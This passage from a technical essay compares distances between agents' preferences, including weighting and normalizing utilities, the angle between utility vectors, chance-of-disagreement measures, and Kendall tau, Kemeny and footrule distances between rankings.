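Suppose the third option in (1, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0) has weight w and the other two share the rest equally. The formula then simplifies to r = (9w − 1)/(9w + 1). This is 0.50 when w is ⅓ and 0.69 when w is ⅗, the same values as with one and three copies of the third option. It is 0 when w is 1/9 and approaches −1 as w shrinks towards 0. *Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010) proves a similar equivalence for distances between rankings, where giving an item a weight of 3 has the same effect as listing it three times.

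One natural weight for an option is the probability that it will come up. In the example of the drinks, equal weights give the poison a quarter of the total. If the poison's weight is 1 in 1,000 and the safe drinks share the rest equally, the correlation is still 0.97. If its weight is 1 in a million, the correlation is −0.89, which better describes two people whose choices will almost always be between safe drinks such as tea and water. An important option can deserve more weight than its probability, for example when the comparison is meant to show whether two agents agree about disasters.

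Both agents need the same weights. If each agent's own expectations set its weights, two agents with the same preference could get different representatives, and the distance between them would no longer be zero. The weights also shouldn't change when someone learns something, because the measured distance would then change even if the preferences hadn't. For similar reasons, *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proposes weights based on how likely each option was before any evidence.

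No option should have a weight of exactly 0, because agents could then disagree about it without affecting the distance. Sourbut and colleagues consider counting only the outcomes that self-interested players would reach in a game. They decide against it, arguing that how a game turns out doesn't change how far the players' preferences differ. *STARC* notes that Gleave and colleagues' Pearson-based distance between reward functions similarly requires the chosen distribution to cover all states and actions.

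### Removing duplicates

The analyst can easily handle exact duplicates by merging them or letting them share one option's weight. In the example with three copies of the worst option, giving each copy a weight of 1/9 restores the correlation of 0.50. Whether two options are duplicates should depend on what they are, not on whether an agent likes them equally. Someone may value a concert and a meal both at 0.6, but they are still different options.

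Near-duplicates are harder to handle. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) develop rules by which similar items share weight. Their main application is benchmarks, where several similar tests can dominate a total score, but they also mention political questionnaires. Without such rules, if a questionnaire had ten questions about tax and one about schools, a comparison of voters would mostly reflect their views on tax.

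Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that giving a cluster of near-copies the same total weight as a single member would have alone conflicts with giving near-copies similar weights. Suppose one item is far from three others that lie close together. Under the first requirement, the distant item gets ½ and the cluster gets ½. If two items in the cluster are much closer to each other than to the third, they should together count as one item, so the third gets ¼ and each of the pair gets ⅛. This holds however small the cluster becomes, so practically identical items have very different weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore require only that adding a near-copy leave the weights of distant items almost unchanged, and they allow the weights of nearby items to shift.

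*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) extends the method to any collection with a measure of similarity between items, by linking items closer than a threshold and combining the resulting weights over a range of thresholds. The analyst still has to supply the measure and decide which similarities matter. When the options are sums of money, the order and spacing of the amounts provide a natural starting point. A list of $0, $10, $20 and $1,000 with equal weights puts three quarters of the weight on the bottom 2% of the range.

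### When the scale should stay

Normalization discards information that we sometimes need. Suppose two neighbors are deciding whether to repair a shared roof, and one would pay $3,000 for the repair and the other $30. Both prefer the repair, so after normalization their preferences over these two options are at distance 0, although their valuations differ by $2,970. The distance of 0 is correct if we want to know whether they would vote the same way, but the dollar difference is more useful for dividing the bill.

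Measuring utility in dollars uses two reference options, a person's current wealth and that wealth plus a dollar, and assumes that the difference between them matters equally to everyone. A dollar usually matters less to a rich person, so willingness to pay can exaggerate how much a rich person wants something.

In the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, one participant prefers the value of $1 to the range rule as a common unit, because real decisions mostly concern small changes, not the best and worst conceivable outcomes. Another replies that the value of $1 depends only on local properties, so two very similar utility functions can get very different weights. The first participant admits that the dollar works badly for moral theories in which money has no value, and suggests a broad basket of resources instead.

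Strength of motivation raises the same issue. Two volunteers may both prefer cleaning a beach to staying at home, but one would give up a whole weekend to do it and the other only ten minutes. Choices between lotteries can't reveal this difference unless the options include something the analyst is willing to treat as equally valuable to both volunteers, such as an hour of free time. If such a unit exists, the analyst can measure each agent's strength of motivation by the number used to divide their utilities in normalization, and report it alongside the distance between the normalized preferences.

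### What to report

A reported distance should come with the list of options, their weights, the normalization and the formula that compares the representatives. The analyst should also repeat the calculation with other defensible choices and say whether the conclusion holds.

Whether A or B is nearer to u depends on the normalization, as the table shows, and also on the weights. If option 2 counts half as much as each of the others, the correlation with u is 0.92 for A and 0.90 for B, so A becomes nearer by correlation too. An analyst should report that A and B are about equally close to u and that their order depends on choices the preferences don't determine.

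Other conclusions depend less on these choices. An agent with utilities (0, 0, 0, 1) is farther from u than A or B is under the range rule, the sum rule and correlation. For correlation, this is true whatever positive weights the options have. Because u singles out option 1, an agent's correlation with u is positive when it rates option 1 above its weighted average utility, as A and B do, and negative when it rates option 1 below that average, as the (0, 0, 0, 1) agent does.

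## Two distances that need no chosen scale: the angle and the chance of disagreement

The choice between normalizing utilities by their range, sum or variance can change which of two agents is nearer to a third. Two distances avoid this choice. One is the angle between two utility functions pictured as arrows, and the other is the chance that two agents disagree about a randomly drawn pair of lotteries. Both still depend on the list of options, and under one assumption they are the same distance in different units.

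### The angle between two agents

We can picture an agent's utilities for m options, u₁, …, uₘ, as an arrow in m-dimensional space. Suppose the agent compares two lotteries, L and M, and let D₁, …, Dₘ be the changes in the options' probabilities from L to M. She prefers M exactly when the inner product of the utilities and these changes, u₁D₁ + … + uₘDₘ, is positive.

The changes in probability add up to 0, so adding the same number to every utility doesn't affect the inner product, and changing the unit of utility doesn't affect the inner product's sign. Once we subtract the average utility, only the arrow's direction matters. Durand and colleagues describe this direction as a gradient because it shows which changes in probability the agent likes best.

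The angle θ between two agents compares their directions. Writing U and V for the two lists of utilities after subtracting each list's average,

θ = arccos[(U₁V₁ + … + UₘVₘ) / (length of U × length of V)].

The expression in square brackets is the Pearson correlation r, so the angle is 0 degrees for identical preferences, 90 degrees when r is 0, and 180 degrees for opposite preferences.

If two agents have utilities (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0), subtracting each agent's average gives (0.367, 0.267, −0.633) and (0.633, −0.267, −0.367). The inner product of these lists is 0.393, and the product of their lengths is 0.607. The correlation is therefore 0.648, and the angle is 49.6 degrees.

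These agents rank the three options identically, so a distance based only on the ranking would be 0. But the first agent would trade the middle option for a gamble between the best and worst only if the chance of the best exceeded 90%, while the second would accept any chance above 10%.

### Angle, Pearson distance and 1 − r

If we scale both arrows to length 1, their tips lie on a sphere of radius 1. The angle θ, in radians, is the length of the shortest path between the tips along the surface. The straight line between them has length 2 sin(θ/2), and the Pearson distance √((1 − r)/2) is half that length, sin(θ/2). For the two agents above, it is sin(24.8°), or about 0.42.

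| Angle | r | 1 − r | Pearson distance | Angle / 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 49.6° | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 135° | −0.71 | 1.71 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 180° | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The Pearson distance increases whenever the angle does, so the nearest agent is the same under both. Unlike Pearson distances, angles add up along the shortest path between two preferences, which makes them more convenient for describing how far someone has moved from one towards the other. For example, the utility functions (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 3) are 90 degrees apart, and (1, 0, 0.27) lies halfway between them. The two angles of 45 degrees add up to 90, but the two Pearson distances of about 0.38 add up to about 0.77, which is more than the direct distance of 0.71.

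With 1 − r, which many researchers call the Pearson distance, the same two steps add up to 0.293 + 0.293 = 0.586, which is less than the direct distance of 1. This happens because 1 − r is twice the square of the Pearson distance as defined here, and squaring shrinks short steps more than long ones. This matters for clustering, the main concern of *Pearson Distance is not a Distance*. An analyst who groups X and Z together because each is close to Y needs X and Z to be close to each other too. With 1 − r, the direct distance can be nearly twice the sum of the two steps, but never more than twice.

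An appendix to the same paper wrongly claims that no strictly convex function of √(1 − r) that starts at 0 is a metric. (A strictly convex function is one whose graph keeps getting steeper.) The angle is such a function, and it is a metric. The general result that the appendix relies on shows only that a strictly convex function breaks the triangle inequality when applied to some metrics.

### Why the angle and not some other distance

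Preferences can also be placed on the edges of a cube, so the sphere needs a justification. Durand and colleagues prove that with four or more options, the angle is the only distance, apart from multiplying it by a constant, that meets three conditions:

- It is a Riemannian metric. Such a metric defines distance as the length of the shortest path, and Pythagoras's theorem holds for very short steps, although the scale may vary with the place and the direction.
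- It is neutral, so renaming the options in the same way for both agents changes nothing.
- Its shortest paths keep every agreement that the two endpoints share, unless the endpoints are opposite preferences.

They explain the last condition with a story in which Betty gradually talks Alice into adopting her preferences. If both initially consider lottery M at least as good as L, it would be odd for Alice to change her mind about this along the way and then change it back. The shortest path from Alice's preferences to Betty's should avoid such reversals.

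For example, suppose Alice has utilities (1, 0.9, 0) and Betty has (1, 0.1, 0). Both prefer the middle option to a gamble with a 5% chance of the best option and a 95% chance of the worst. Everyone with utilities (1, t, 0), where t is between 0.1 and 0.9, has the same preference. A path that lowers t steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 therefore preserves this agreement and all the others, while a path that takes t below 0.05 along the way breaks this one.

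In general, the preferences that keep every agreement between two agents are the weighted sums aU + cV, where neither weight is negative. These sums keep every agreement because any D that has a non-negative inner product with both U and V also has one with aU + cV. Durand and colleagues also prove the converse, that any other preference breaks at least one agreement.

On the sphere, the weighted sums of U and V form an arc of a great circle, so the path condition requires great-circle arcs to be shortest paths. By a theorem of Eugenio Beltrami, a Riemannian metric with these shortest paths has the same curvature everywhere. Since the space of preferences closes up like a sphere, this curvature must be positive. The space is then a round sphere, possibly after a linear change of coordinates, so the distance is an angle computed from some inner product.

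Neutrality, the requirement that all options count alike, determines which inner product to use. Every product UᵢVᵢ must have the same coefficient α, and every product UᵢVⱼ of different options must have the same coefficient β. Because U and V each add up to 0, the sum of both kinds of product, before weighting, is also 0. The products of different options therefore sum to −(U₁V₁ + … + UₘVₘ), and the inner product is (α − β)(U₁V₁ + … + UₘVₘ). The factor α − β cancels when we divide by the lengths of U and V, which leaves the ordinary angle.

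The theorem fails for three options because the preferences then form a circle. There are only two ways around a circle, so the condition on paths rules out very little. In their counterexample, Durand and colleagues give each agent's worst option 0 and best option 1, then measure distance along the edges of the cube. Alice and Betty are 0.8 apart by this measure, and opposite preferences are 3 apart. This distance is neutral and preserves agreements, but it isn't proportional to the angle.

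The theorem also doesn't provide a common unit of utility. Durand and colleagues warn against comparing the standardized utilities of two particular agents. Those agents are about 44 degrees apart, but we can't tell from that angle which of them would gain or lose more from a change of option.

### When the options should not count alike

Neutrality suits Durand and colleagues because they want to define a reference population of voters for studying voting systems in general. Real voters needn't resemble this population. If their observed preferences were concentrated in one region of the sphere, that would show how they differ from it.

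Neutrality is a poor assumption when we know something relevant about the options. Suppose two left-wing candidates have almost the same program and a third is right-wing. Each candidate has one voter who cares only about electing them, so the three voters' utilities are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Any neutral distance must put every pair of voters equally far apart, and the angle between each pair is 120 degrees. Yet most people would say the two left-wing voters are closer to each other than to the right-wing voter.

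If the similar candidates share their weight, so that the weights are ¼, ¼ and ½, the weighted correlation gives an angle of 109 degrees between the two left-wing voters and 125 degrees between each of them and the right-wing voter. The weighted angle comes from a different inner product, so it satisfies the other two conditions of the theorem. Weights alone can't bring the angle between the two left-wing voters below 90 degrees, because their weighted correlation is always negative, but an inner product that also accounts for the similarity between candidates could.

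Neutrality is also hard to defend for sums of money, because almost everyone prefers more money to less. Durand and colleagues recommend including such information when it's available. The angle is therefore a sensible default when the analyst knows nothing about the options, and otherwise needs adjusting.

### The chance of disagreement

In *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, Ha and Haddawy (2013 online edition; first published in 1998) wanted to build systems that recommend films or help with other decisions without a long interview. Such a system would ask a new user a few questions, find the most similar user in its database and use that person's preferences as a first guess. This requires a measure of similarity. They thought distances between normalized utilities depended too much on an arbitrary choice of scale, so they took a different approach.

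The probabilistic distance is the probability that two agents rank two randomly drawn alternatives differently. It applies to both lotteries and options with certain outcomes. In *Similarity of personal preferences*, Ha and Haddawy (2003) trace it to Kendall's tau, a measure based on how many pairs two rankings order differently. For lotteries, the original definition draws both alternatives independently and uniformly from all possible lotteries over the options.

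Rescaling an agent's utilities doesn't change how the agent ranks any two lotteries, so it doesn't change the probabilistic distance. The distance is symmetric by definition. It satisfies the triangle inequality because if agents 1 and 3 rank a pair differently, agent 2 must disagree with at least one of them about that pair. The chance that 1 and 3 disagree is therefore at most the chance that 1 and 2 disagree plus the chance that 2 and 3 disagree.

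The distance is 0 only for identical preferences. If two utility functions are not positive affine transformations of each other, the pairs of lotteries on which the agents disagree fill two cones with positive volume, so a random pair has a positive chance of being one of them. When neither agent is indifferent, disagreeing with v means agreeing with −v. The distances from u to v and from u to −v therefore add up to 1, and only the opposite preference can be at distance 1 from u.

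Total indifference is a special case here too, because Ha and Haddawy count it as a conflict when one agent is indifferent between two alternatives and the other is not. Total indifference is therefore at distance 1 from every other preference, the same distance as between opposites. Counting each such conflict as one half would make this distance 0.5.

### Drawing random lotteries

Calculating the probability exactly means finding the volume of a many-sided region in 2m − 2 dimensions, which quickly becomes impractical. Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2013), in *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*, which first appeared in 2001, estimate it by sampling instead. To draw one lottery over m options, they proceed as follows:

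1. Draw m − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Sort them, and put 0 at the start and 1 at the end.
3. Use the m gaps between neighboring numbers as the options' probabilities.

With three options, the draws 0.62 and 0.25 give the lottery (0.25, 0.37, 0.38), and 0.10 and 0.85 give (0.10, 0.75, 0.15). The agent with utilities (1, 0.9, 0) values these lotteries at 0.583 and 0.775, so she prefers the second. The agent with utilities (1, 0.1, 0) values them at 0.287 and 0.175 and prefers the first, so this pair counts as a disagreement.

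The estimate is the share of sampled pairs on which the agents disagree. For these two agents, 10,000 pairs usually put it within one percentage point of the true probability. Using the gaps matters because the simpler method of drawing three random numbers and dividing each by their sum produces too many lotteries with nearly equal probabilities.

### How the two distances fit together

An agent prefers M to L when the change D makes an angle of less than 90° with the agent's arrow. To compare two agents, we need only the part of D in the plane of their arrows. In that plane, each agent's line of indifference is at right angles to the agent's arrow, so the two lines cross at the same angle θ as the arrows. The agents disagree when this part of D falls in either of two opposite wedges between the lines, each θ degrees wide.

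If D is equally likely to point in every direction, the chance of disagreement is the combined width of the wedges divided by the full circle:

2θ / 360° = θ / 180°.

The agents with utilities (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) are 49.6 degrees apart, so they disagree about 49.6/180, or about 28%, of such pairs. The angle obeys the triangle inequality because it is proportional to the chance of disagreement, and every chance of disagreement obeys that inequality.

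Uniformly drawn lotteries don't quite meet the assumption. With three options, the possible changes D fill a regular hexagon, and D is slightly more likely to point towards a corner than towards the middle of a side. The line of indifference for utilities (1, t, 0) crosses two opposite sides of the hexagon, each at the fraction t of its length. The lines for t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 therefore enclose 80% of one sixth of the hexagon on each side of the centre, and the exact chance of disagreement is 2 × 0.8/6, or 26.7%.

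For any two agents who agree on the best and the worst of three options, the same calculation gives a chance of disagreement equal to the difference between their matching probabilities for the middle option, divided by 3. In the original paper, Ha and Haddawy mistakenly report a distance of 1/9 between Xaviera, who has utilities (0, 1, 2), and Yvette, who has (1, 3, 4). The middle option's matching probabilities are ½ and ⅔, so the correct distance is 1/18, or 5.6%. The angle between their preferences, 10.9 degrees, gives a similar 6.1%. Ha and Haddawy are still right that Yvette is closer to Xaviera than a third person, Zelda, is, because Zelda's distance from Xaviera is ⅓.

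With three options, the uniform method and the angle formula give chances of disagreement that never differ by more than about 1.2 percentage points. With four options, two agents who each care about only one option, and not the same one, are 109.5 degrees apart. The formula gives them a 60.8% chance of disagreement, while uniformly drawn lotteries give exactly 60%.

This small difference shows how much the uniqueness theorem depends on its first condition. The chance of disagreement over uniformly drawn lotteries treats all options alike. Its shortest paths also preserve agreements, because an agent on such a path agrees with both endpoints wherever they agree with each other, and disagrees with exactly one of them wherever they don't. But this distance isn't proportional to the angle, so it can't be a Riemannian metric. With three options, it is exactly one third of the distance along the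 edges of the cube. Someone who doesn't insist on Pythagorean geometry for short steps therefore has more than one neutral distance to choose from.

### Which lotteries to draw

The choice of lotteries usually matters far more than the difference between these two formulas. The agents with utilities (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) never disagree when choosing between two of the three options for certain. They disagree on 27% of uniformly drawn pairs of lotteries. If we always offer the middle option against a gamble between the best and the worst, with the chance of the best drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, they disagree 80% of the time, because they differ whenever that chance is between 10% and 90%.

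For this reason, Ha and colleagues also define a version that averages the disagreements over all pairs in a known, finite set of alternatives. They recommend it when the analyst knows what the agents will choose between, and note that deciding which alternatives to include is subtle.

The earlier example of the poisoned drink shows why. With all four drinks counted equally, the two people with opposite tastes in tea, coffee and water are only 0.9 degrees apart, so they disagree on about 0.5% of lottery pairs. The lotteries carry a 25% chance of poison on average, unlike the choices these people usually face.

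### Preferences that are only partly known

A recommender system usually has only partial information about a user's utility function. Suppose a user says she finds lottery q at least as good as lottery p. Every utility function that fits her answer must give q at least as high an expected utility as p, which is a linear inequality. Each further answer adds another inequality, and multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change whether it satisfies them. The functions that fit all her answers therefore form a cone with flat sides and its tip at the origin.

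Ha and colleagues define the distance between two partly known preferences as the average chance of disagreement between two utility functions, one drawn at random from each user's cone. They estimate this average from many draws. Drawing from a cone is difficult when there are many options, so they start with a function that fits the user's answers and propose a small random step. If the new function also fits, they move to it; otherwise they stay where they are. After enough steps, the current function is close to a uniform draw from the cone. Large steps reach distant parts of the cone sooner, but small steps make it easier to leave narrow corners.

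Under this definition, an incomplete preference is at a positive distance from itself. Suppose we know only how a user ranks three options and that she prefers the middle one to an even gamble between the other two. If the worst option has utility 0 and the best has 1, the middle one can have any utility between 0.5 and 1. Two uniform draws from that interval differ by ⅙ on average, so the average chance of disagreement is 1/18, or 5.6%. If we knew only her ranking, it would be 11.1%.

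This makes sense when two people have given the same answers, because they may still disagree about questions they haven't been asked. But it means the distance is no longer a metric or a pseudometric. *Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, an early workshop paper by Ha, Le and Haddawy, called it a metric, but the two later papers corrected this.

More seriously, the problem of scale comes back, because drawing a utility function "uniformly" from a cone requires a normalization. In the example, if we fix the best and worst options at 1 and 0, the middle option's matching probability has a median of 0.75. If we instead fix the middle option at 1 and the worst at 0, the best option can have any utility between 1 and 2, and a uniform draw from that interval gives a median of 0.67. The average distance can therefore differ even though the answers are the same.

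An interval avoids this problem. Ha and Haddawy also suggest reporting the smallest and largest distances compatible with what each person has said. For two people who gave the answers above, the chance of disagreement over uniform lotteries lies between 0 and 16.7%, whichever scale we use. A cautious analyst would call user A closer to B than to C only if A's largest possible distance from B is below A's smallest possible distance from C. This rule will often fail to determine which user is closer, whereas the average always produces an answer.

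To test the average on films, Ha and Haddawy asked 10 graduate students for their full preferences over 50 films, then replayed one student's interview. As the answers accumulated, the set of closest matches shrank until it contained only preferences identical to that student's own. This shows that the method can recognize a person whose preferences are already in the database, but not that a stranger's nearest neighbor is a good guide to the stranger's taste. Ha and colleagues later reported that their film recommender, DIVA, made more accurate recommendations with the probabilistic distance than with Pearson correlation. This is better evidence, but those comparisons involved films chosen for certain, not lotteries.

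### A study of gambles over years of life

To test the method on lotteries, Ha and colleagues used data from an earlier psychology experiment by Miyamoto and Eraker. In that experiment, 44 undergraduates at the University of Michigan considered 42 gambles about how long they would live in good health. For each gamble, they named the number of years that would be equally good if guaranteed. For example, one gamble offered an even chance of 1 year or 10 years. If a student answered 4.5, then u(1) + u(10) = 2u(4.5).

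Six students didn't finish in time or didn't understand the task, which left 38. Each had answered every question four times, and Ha and colleagues averaged the four answers. They divided the range from 0 to 36 years into eighths of a year, which gave 289 possible outcomes, and set u(0) = 0 and u(36) = 1. They also assumed that nobody considers a longer life worse than a shorter one.

Only 3 of the 38 students gave answers that a utility function of this kind could fit. For each of the others, Ha and colleagues added the answers one at a time in random order for as long as some function still fitted them. They then drew utility functions for all 38 students by random walks of 1,000 steps, calculated the distances between them, and repeated the process 1,000 times. A program used the average distances to sort the students into clusters.

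The calculation took about half an hour on an ordinary computer of the time. It worked even though different students' functions were based on different sets of answers, whereas correlating the raw answers would have required everyone to answer the same questions. However, the distances for 35 students depend on which of their inconsistent answers came first, and Ha and colleagues didn't check whether the clusters predicted any further choices.

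The random lotteries also had little in common with the gambles in the experiment. A uniformly drawn lottery over 289 outcomes spreads its probability across the whole range from 0 to 36 years, and in about nine out of ten such lotteries, the average length of life is within a year of 18. The distances therefore measure disagreement about how to rank broad mixtures that are very similar to one another. Two students could differ sharply about an even chance of 1 year or 10 years and still rank most of these mixtures the same way.

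## Kendall tau and Kemeny distances between rankings

Few of the students who judged gambles over years of life gave answers that a utility function could fit. An analyst who distrusts such answers can compare only the order in which two agents rank the options. The blog post *rankings versus ratings* (2015) reports that ratings are much harder to get from people than preferences, and are often unreliable. In elections, or when a committee ranks research projects, people often express only which option they prefer and not by how much, as Cook, Kress and Seiford note in *An axiomatic approach to distance on partial orderings* (1986).

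A distance between rankings needs no normalization, because applying any increasing function to either agent's utilities leaves it unchanged. But it discards all information about risk, so two agents with utilities (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) are at distance 0.

### Counting pairs

The Kendall tau distance is the number of pairs of options that two strict rankings order differently. Suppose one agent ranks a over b over c over d, and another ranks b over a over d over c. They disagree only on the pairs (a, b) and (c, d), so the distance is 2. The Kendall tau distance is also the smallest number of swaps of neighboring options needed to turn one ranking into the other.

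With m options there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Dividing the distance by this number gives the probability that the agents disagree about a randomly drawn pair, which is 2/6 = 1/3 in the example. This is Ha and Haddawy's probabilistic distance, applied to pairs of riskless options instead of pairs of lotteries.

The coefficient tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, measures similarity:

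tau = (pairs in the same order − reversed pairs) / all pairs.

It runs from 1 for identical strict rankings to −1 for opposite ones. In the example it is (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3.

The Kemeny distance extends the count to rankings with ties. Each reversed pair adds 2, and each pair that is tied in only one of the rankings adds 1. The two agents in the example have two reversed pairs and no ties, so their Kemeny distance is 2 × 2 = 4. Some papers, including Lederer's *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026), use the same name for a count that adds only 1 for each reversed pair, so figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two.

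Mirkin and Fenner (2016), in *Tied rankings, ordered partitions, and weak orders*, give a simple interpretation of the numbers 2 and 1. Each agent's ranking can be written as a list of the statements "x is at least as good as y" that are true for that agent. The Kemeny distance is the number of statements that appear on only one of the two lists. If one agent prefers a to b and the other prefers b to a, each list has one statement that the other lacks, so the pair adds 2 to the distance. If the second agent is indifferent instead, her list has both statements and the first agent's has only one, so the pair adds 1.

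### Kemeny's conditions

Kemeny (1959), in *Mathematics without Numbers*, started from five conditions that a distance between rankings should meet, rather than from this formula. The proof that only one formula meets them appeared in a 1962 book he wrote with J. Laurie Snell.

- Metric: the distance is a metric on rankings, not just a pseudometric.
- Betweenness: if ranking S lies between R and T, the distance from R to T equals the distance from R to S plus the distance from S to T.
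- Neutrality: renaming the options in the same way in both rankings changes nothing.
- Reducibility: if two rankings agree on everything at the top and at the bottom, deleting those options doesn't change the distance.
- Normalization: the smallest positive distance is 1.

A ranking S lies between rankings R and T if it keeps every judgment they share. If both put x above y, so does S, and if both tie them, so does S. If R puts x above y and T ties them, S may do either. If R and T order the pair in opposite ways, S may order it either way or tie it. Durand and colleagues require something similar of the path from Alice's preferences to Betty's. Kemeny's condition also requires the distances from R to S and from S to T to add up to the distance from R to T.

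Betweenness does most of the work in the derivation. Consider the two ways of reversing three options by swapping neighbors:

abc → bac → bca → cba

abc → acb → cab → cba

The first route swaps the top two options, then the bottom two, then the top two again. The second route swaps the bottom two, then the top two, then the bottom two again. By neutrality, every swap at the top has the same length t and every swap at the bottom has the same length s. All the intermediate rankings lie between abc and cba, so betweenness gives 2t + s = 2s + t, and therefore t = s. The same argument works for any three consecutive places in a longer ranking, so every swap of neighbors has the same length, c. We can turn any strict ranking into any other by swapping neighbors so that each swap removes one reversed pair and creates none. The distance between two strict rankings is therefore c times the number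 of reversed pairs.

The same two conditions determine the distances to rankings with ties. A tie between x and y lies between "x over y" and "y over x", and exchanging the names of x and y swaps these two rankings but leaves the tie unchanged. The tie must therefore be halfway, at distance c/2 from each. If we break all the ties in a larger group in one order and then in the reverse order, the tied ranking is halfway between the two results. Breaking a single tie is the smallest possible change, so normalization sets c/2 to 1, and a reversed pair counts 2. If we allowed only strict rankings, the smallest change would be a swap, c would be 1, and the result would be the Kendall tau distance.

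This derivation doesn't use reducibility. Kemeny and Snell's proof relied on that condition, but *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance* (Can and Storcken, working paper 2013, journal article 2018) shows that it is redundant and that the remaining conditions are all needed. Without betweenness, we could use a distance that is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for all others. Without neutrality, we could count disagreements about one chosen option twice.

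The uniqueness result is only as convincing as the betweenness condition. Betweenness and neutrality together make all swaps equally long, so anyone who thinks a disagreement about first place matters more than one about last place has to reject at least one of the two conditions.

*Distances Between Partial Preference Orderings* (Dezert, Shekhovtsov and Sałabun, 2024) proposes a distance that violates betweenness, one of Kemeny's axioms, although the paper claims that it meets them all, as the Kemeny distance does. Each ranking is recorded as a table with 1 where the row option beats the column option, −1 where it loses and 0 for a tie, and the distance between two rankings is the Euclidean distance between their tables. By the paper's own figures, one swap has length √8, or about 2.8, and reversing three options has length √24, or about 4.9. The reversal consists of three swaps, so betweenness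 requires its length to be the sum of theirs, which is about 8.5.

Many applications divide the Kemeny distance by its largest possible value, but the normalized distance violates reducibility. If two agents rank only a and b, in opposite orders, their normalized distance is 1. If we add eight options that both agents rank below a and b, in the same order, the distance falls to 1/45 because they disagree about only one of the 45 pairs. The normalized distance between rankings therefore depends on which options are listed, as correlation does.

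The Kemeny distance needs no special case for total indifference. The distance between total indifference and any strict ranking is the number of pairs of options. With four options, this is 6, half the distance between opposite rankings. Shrinking the utilities (3, 2, 1) towards (2, 2, 2) doesn't cause the problem it causes for distances between utilities, because the ranking stays at distance 3 from total indifference until the utilities are equal.

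### Spearman's footrule

The psychologist Charles Spearman, who began the comparison of rankings, treated ranks as if they were ordinary numbers. His footrule adds up how many places each option moves from one ranking to the other. Every option moves one place between the rankings a > b > c > d and b > a > d > c, so the footrule is 4.

Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that K ≤ F ≤ 2K for any two strict rankings, where K is the Kendall tau distance and F is the footrule distance.

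The upper bound holds because K swaps of neighboring options are enough to turn one ranking into the other, and each swap adds at most 2 to the footrule, since it moves two options by one place.

For the lower bound, we assign each reversed pair to one of its two options and show that no option receives more pairs than the number of places it moves. Suppose x is above y in the first ranking and below it in the second. If y's new place is x's old place or lower, we assign the pair to x. Then y's new place is one of those from x's old place down to the one just above x's new place. There are as many of these as the number of places x moves, so x receives at most that many pairs. If y's new place is above x's old place, we assign the pair to y. Then x's old place lies strictly between y's new and old places, so y receives fewer pairs than the number of places it moves. No option receives pairs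 in both ways, because the first requires it to move down and the second requires it to move up. The total number of reversed pairs therefore can't exceed the footrule.

Swapping two adjacent options reaches the upper bound, with K = 1 and F = 2. Reversing a long ranking comes close to the lower bound. With ten options, for example, K is 45 and F is 50.

The two measures can still disagree about which ranking is nearer. Suppose one agent ranks eight options from a to h in alphabetical order. A second agent's ranking swaps a with b, c with d, e with f and g with h, and a third agent's swaps a with d. The second ranking is nearer to the first by the Kendall tau distance, with 4 reversed pairs against 5. The third is nearer by the footrule, with 6 places against 8. Swapping a and d reverses five pairs because both options also pass b and c, while the footrule depends only on how far each option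 moves.

The footrule violates betweenness, since reversing three options moves them 4 places in total, but the three swaps needed to reverse them move them 2 places each, for a total of 6. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the analyst wants to count judgments about pairs or changes of position. *Priority Ranking and Consensus Formation* sets out axioms for distances between lists of ranks and proves that only one measure satisfies them also, so a proof of uniqueness can't settle which axioms to adopt.

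### Ties

Kendall's coefficient also has a version for rankings with ties, usually called tau-b:

tau-b = (pairs in the same order − reversed pairs) / √(pairs not tied in the first ranking × pairs not tied in the second).

Without ties, both factors under the root equal the number of pairs, so tau-b is the same as tau.

Tau-b is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, one for each agent. An agent's vector has an entry for each pair of options, which is 1 if the agent prefers the first option, −1 if the agent prefers the second and 0 for a tie. Mirkin and Fenner describe tau-b as the Pearson correlation between two tables of these signs. Each table contains every pair in both directions, with opposite signs, so its average is zero and the correlation equals the cosine.

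| Ranking | a and b | a and c | b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over (b tied with c) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a over b over c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (a tied with b) over c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The cosine is 2/√6, or about 0.82, between the first and second rows and between the second and third. Between the first and third rows, it is 1/2. If we used 1 − tau-b as a distance, the distances from the first row to the second and from the second to the third would total about 0.37. This is less than the direct distance of 0.50 from the first to the third, which violates the triangle inequality. The corresponding Kemeny distances are 1, 1 and 2, and they add up exactly because the second ranking lies between the other two.

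For strict rankings, 1 − tau obeys the triangle inequality because it is twice the share of reversed pairs. Ties make the vectors of signs different lengths, so 1 − tau-b is no longer a count of pairs. Taking the square root, as in the Pearson distance, restores the triangle inequality. For the three comparisons, √((1 − tau-b)/2) is 0.30, 0.30 and 0.50. Neither version is defined for total indifference, because its vector is all zeros and has no direction.

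The Kemeny distance fails the opposites test once ties are allowed. The opposite of "a over (b tied with c)" is "(b tied with c) over a". These two rankings reverse two pairs and agree on the tie, so their distance is 4. But "b over c over a" is farther from the first ranking, at distance 5, because it also breaks the tie. Tau-b avoids this problem because only the exact opposite gives a cosine of −1.

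If a reversed pair counts 1, the penalty p for a pair tied in only one ranking is still a choice. In their 2006 work on rankings with ties, Ronald Fagin and co-authors showed that the total over all pairs is a metric when p is between 1/2 and 1, inclusive. The lower limit comes from the triangle inequality. Going from a over b to a tie and then to b over a adds up to 2p, and the direct distance is 1, so 2p must be at least 1. If p is at least 1/2, the inequality holds for every pair and therefore for the sum.

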